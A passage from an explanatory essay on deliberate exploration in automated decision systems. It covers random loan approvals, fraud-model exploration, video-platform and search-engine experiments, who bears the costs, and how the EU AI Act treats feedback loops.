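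In return, the lender learned that its usual way of comparing models, by their performance on accepted borrowers, didn't work. The researchers trained many versions of a scoring model and ranked them twice, once on accepted borrowers and once on the unscored loans. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so choosing the version that did best on accepted borrowers was no better than picking one at random. All the versions used the same algorithm, and some may have differed very little in quality, which would also weaken the correlation.

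Kozodoi and colleagues (2024) used randomly approved loans to check a method for estimating how well a model would do on all applicants, including those the lender refuses. They estimate that using this method to decide how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%. The two papers share four authors and may draw on the same trial. A lender can therefore use a single batch of random loans to validate a cheaper method for everyday use, but the validation only covers the period when the loans were made.

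Lenders can reduce the cost of exploration by excluding the riskiest applicants from it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a minimum credit score for exploration. It gives drift as one reason to explore, because American credit scores have been trending upwards and a cutoff based on old data may no longer be the best one. The lender would still learn nothing about applicants below the minimum.

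A payment company can explore by letting through a few of the payments its fraud model would block. Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments a month, averaging €80, and lets a random 1% of them through. If 60 of these 100 payments turn out to be fraudulent, the fraud costs €4,800. The other 40 are genuine, which suggests that the company wrongly blocks about 4,000 payments a month. It could lose less money by letting through more of the borderline payments and fewer of the obvious frauds, as long as it records each payment's probability of being let through.

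Criminals, unlike most borrowers or travellers, can take advantage of this kind of exploration. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The company can prevent this by randomizing once per card or account instead of once per payment.

### Unfamiliar videos

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2024) studies a short-video platform with billions of users. It explains why an ordinary A/B test often finds that exploration has no effect on how much people use a platform, or reduces it. Unfamiliar videos tend to lower engagement at once, while the benefits take months to appear. The test's two groups of users also share the same videos. If exploration in one group uncovers a good video, the platform starts recommending it to the other group too, and the difference between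 the groups disappears.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. Each group had its own 5% of users and 5% of videos, and all videos by the same creator went to the same group. The proportions had to match because 5% of users would have little effect on the whole catalogue. The platform reserved some recommendation slots for new or little-watched videos in one group and recommended videos as usual in the other.

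A video lost its reserved places after receiving a set number of positive responses, and only later responses counted towards the result. This kept the extra exposure from counting as success. Within a week, the exploring group had 119% more videos with over 100 later responses. Over three months, it had 48% more videos with over 10,000 responses, 51% more with over a million and 54% more with over 10 million. The gap grew over time, partly because creators in that group produced more videos that found an audience.

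The benefit to users is less certain. In a separate four-week experiment, the researchers randomly hid part of the catalogue from some users, and the number of satisfied daily users fell. They infer that a larger supply of successful videos would make users more satisfied. This is plausible, but hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so the effect of adding new ones could be smaller.

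Another experiment tested whether exploration produces better training data. Su and colleagues trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from the usual system, then ran both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring system's data, and its advantage kept growing over three months. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how much a closed loop harms a live recommender.

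Finally, the researchers built exploration into the ranking itself and tested it for six weeks on 0.3% of traffic, with an equal share for comparison. The new system ranked videos by scores drawn at random from a range around the predicted chance that a user would finish each one, instead of by the prediction itself. The range was wider for combinations of user and video unlike those in the training data. In practice, these mostly involved new and less popular videos.

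Positive responses to new videos rose by 1% to 3%, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose steadily, so this form of exploration appeared to bring a net benefit within weeks, even in an ordinary A/B test. It affected the catalogue much less than the reserved places did. In a test that split videos as well as users, the number of videos that gained an audience within a week rose by only about 5%.

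### Noise in a search engine

A system can also explore by making small changes to every decision. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) propose this for a search engine that uses many connected models. Their example is a model that predicts whether a search result is news, partly from how often people click on it. If the search engine features results that the model classifies as news, people click on them more, and the model then assigns them a higher probability of being news.

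Engineers could look for such effects by switching the model off, but other software may depend on its output. The researchers instead add a small random number v to each prediction and check whether tomorrow's prediction for the same item is related to it. Nothing else in the system depends on v, so any relation must be feedback. In the simplest case,

tomorrow's prediction = prediction without added noise + β·v

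where β is the strength of the feedback. Estimating β by ordinary regression gives

variance of the estimate = V/(n·σ²)

Here V is the natural variance of tomorrow's predictions, σ² is the variance of the added noise and n is the number of predictions. If the engineers halve the size of the noise, they need four times as many predictions for the same precision.

The engineers can also reduce V by subtracting the part of each prediction they can forecast from today's value. Suppose predictions differ between items with a standard deviation of 2, but tomorrow's prediction usually falls within about 0.5 of what today's would suggest. Subtracting the forecast reduces V from 4 to 0.25, so they need only a sixteenth as many predictions.

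Wager and colleagues also give the formulas needed to decide whether the noise is worth its cost. Let M be the average squared prediction. Ignoring the feedback causes an average squared error of β²·M. Estimating the feedback and correcting for it causes an error of

V·M/(n·σ²) + σ²

where the first term comes from the imprecise estimate and the second from the noise itself. They leave the best noise level for further research, but in this simple case it follows from setting the derivative to zero:

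σ² = √(V·M/n)

With V = 0.25, M = 4 and n = 50,000, the best noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the total error is 0.009. Ignoring feedback of β = 0.1 would cause an error of 0.04, so the noise is worthwhile. If β were 0.04, ignoring it would cause an error of only 0.006, and the engineers would do better not to add noise.

The researchers tried the method on logs from a model in use at a search engine, but not on live traffic. They took about 100,000 records, used half to fit the model, and added artificial feedback and noise to the other half. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a prediction of 50% to about 52.5%. The method recovered the shape of the feedback fairly well, even though the artificial feedback broke one of its assumptions. It could not recover any effect that was the same for every prediction. The pilot shows that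 a small amount of noise can be enough to detect feedback, but it did not measure how much the noise would have harmed the search engine or its users.

### Comparing the prices

| System | Share explored | Price | What the operator learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek border tests | About 40% of tests | About 20% lower infection rate among people tested | Up-to-date infection rates by country |
| American tax audits, 2006–2011 | About one return in 10,000 | Over half of these audits found nothing | How much tax goes unpaid, and how this changes |
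| Simulated tax audits | About 10% of audits | About 5% less revenue | A less biased estimate of unpaid tax |
| Kreditech loans | 3.3% of applications | 1.7 times the usual default rate | That its usual model comparisons were unreliable |
| Video platform | Some places in recommendations | Not published | That about 50% more videos could reach large audiences |
| Search engine pilot | Every prediction, slightly | Not measured | That the method could find artificial feedback |

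The first four losses are easier to compare per exploratory case. A Greek exploratory test found about half as many infections as an average targeted test. A random audit in the simulation lost about 71% of the revenue. An unscored loan was 70% more likely to default than an ordinary one. The loss per exploratory case is therefore large in all three settings, and the total depends mainly on the number of cases. If 10% of audits each lose 71% of their revenue, the total loss should be about 7%, which is close to the 5% in the simulation.

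Greece explored far more than the others because infection rates changed within days and fewer than one in a hundred travellers was infected. Loan defaults are much more common, so each loan provides more information than a border test, and default rates usually change more slowly.

These cases probably make exploration look better than it usually is. Every study has authors who built the system, worked for its operator or relied on the operator for data, and an operator has little reason to publish an experiment that lost money and taught it nothing. Su and colleagues acknowledge that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, but do not say by how much. There can be good reasons for such gaps, but outsiders still cannot check how much was lost to exploration. Privacy law, for example, prevents the IRS from releasing even anonymised tax data, and the Greek researchers rescaled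 their infection counts to protect confidentiality.

### Who bears the cost

Exploration burdens the people it selects as well as the operator. A taxpayer who did nothing wrong spends time on an audit, and a traveller chosen for an exploratory test in Greece had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours until the result came. Greece had a fixed number of tests, so exploration shifted isolation from travellers with a higher estimated risk to those with a lower or less certain one, without increasing the number who isolated. It also let some infected people through.

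**Random loans.** If the lender from earlier approves, at random, 82 applicants a month that it would otherwise refuse, and 15% of them default, about 70 people get a loan they can repay and 12 get one they can't. Those 12 may end up with debt collectors and a damaged credit record. They asked for the loan, which makes consent easier than in the other cases. But they may assume the lender thinks they can afford it, when its model rates them a poor risk. To run the lottery fairly, the lender would at least have to tell them this.

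The argument for random loans is that refusing everyone also harms people. Once the group has become safer, the lender turns away thousands of people a month who would have repaid. They far outnumber the 12 people who default, but their losses are easy to overlook because none of them can prove they would have repaid, while the people who default can be identified and can complain.

**Random patrols.** Sending officers to randomly chosen places exposes residents, who cannot decline a patrol, to stops and searches with no basis in the forecasts. It also takes officers away from places where they might prevent a crime. Based on Jabri's field study, removing 1,000 boxes from officers' maps might allow about three more serious crimes, minus any that the random patrols prevent elsewhere.

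Existing patrols also impose a burden, and without data from other areas nobody can tell whether that burden falls in the right places. A police department could reduce the harm from random patrols by making them visible but telling officers to stop people only on the usual grounds. It would then learn less about offences that officers discover only through searches. Repeated victim surveys would be a gentler alternative for crimes with victims.

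**Withheld risk scores.** A hospital that keeps a holdout set withholds a risk score that may help patients. While doctors don't know whether the score improves care, withholding it at random is justified in the same way as any clinical trial, and the patients without it may do better. In the radiotherapy example, the score led doctors to withhold a treatment that worked. Withholding the score is harder to justify once a trial has shown that it helps, because the hospital is then accepting a known harm to some patients for the benefit of later ones. For the pre-eclampsia score, the estimated harm from the holdout was a small fraction of the harm of giving nobody a score.

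Asking patients for consent respects their choice but can bias the result. Suppose half the patients agree and have a 10% risk, while the other half refuse and have a 30% risk. The hospital would measure 10%, although the average across all patients is 20%, and it would miss any later change among those who refused. Randomising the volunteers gives a fair comparison between care with and without the score only for people like them. Where taking part adds little risk, a hospital might instead tell all patients about the holdout set and let them opt out, which usually keeps more of them in the study.

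Compensation raises a similar problem if it changes the behavior being measured. Henderson and colleagues cite a law article by Sarah Lawsky on compensating audited taxpayers. Paying people after an audit does not change a return they have already filed. But if a lender promised in advance not to pursue defaulters among the borrowers it had approved at random, more of them might default, and the lender would no longer learn how refused applicants repay ordinary loans. It could instead offer smaller loans, or forgive some of the debt later without announcing this in advance.

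Random selection can also be fairer than targeting, because everyone in a group has the same chance of being selected. In tax enforcement it helps deter evasion too, since people who know they will never be audited may stop reporting their income honestly. But Henderson and colleagues found that the algorithms that collected more revenue tended to audit people with higher incomes, so adding random audits would shift some of the burden to people with lower incomes, who may find an audit harder to cope with.

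### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops directly, but only in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence inputs for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

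The Act does not specify those measures. It doesn't require random loans, holdout sets or any other form of exploration, although a developer could use exploration to show that it had addressed the problem. A developer might also argue that reweighting old data was enough, even though reweighting cannot recover outcomes for people the system always refuses.

The rule also applies only to systems that keep learning. A lender's model that never changes falls outside it, even if the lender wrongly refuses the same group for years. The rule is less clear about a model that the lender retrains and replaces every month. The Act's separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after release applies to both models, but a developer can fulfil it with data on accepted applicants alone unless a regulator asks for more.

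The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Most recommender systems and search engines also fall outside the high-risk category. Of the systems in this section, Eva would probably fit the rule best. It learned from new results every day, and the Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess the health risks posed by people entering the EU.

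The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for its listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A postponement takes effect only after the European Parliament and the Council adopt it and it is published in the EU's Official Journal, so developers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to them.
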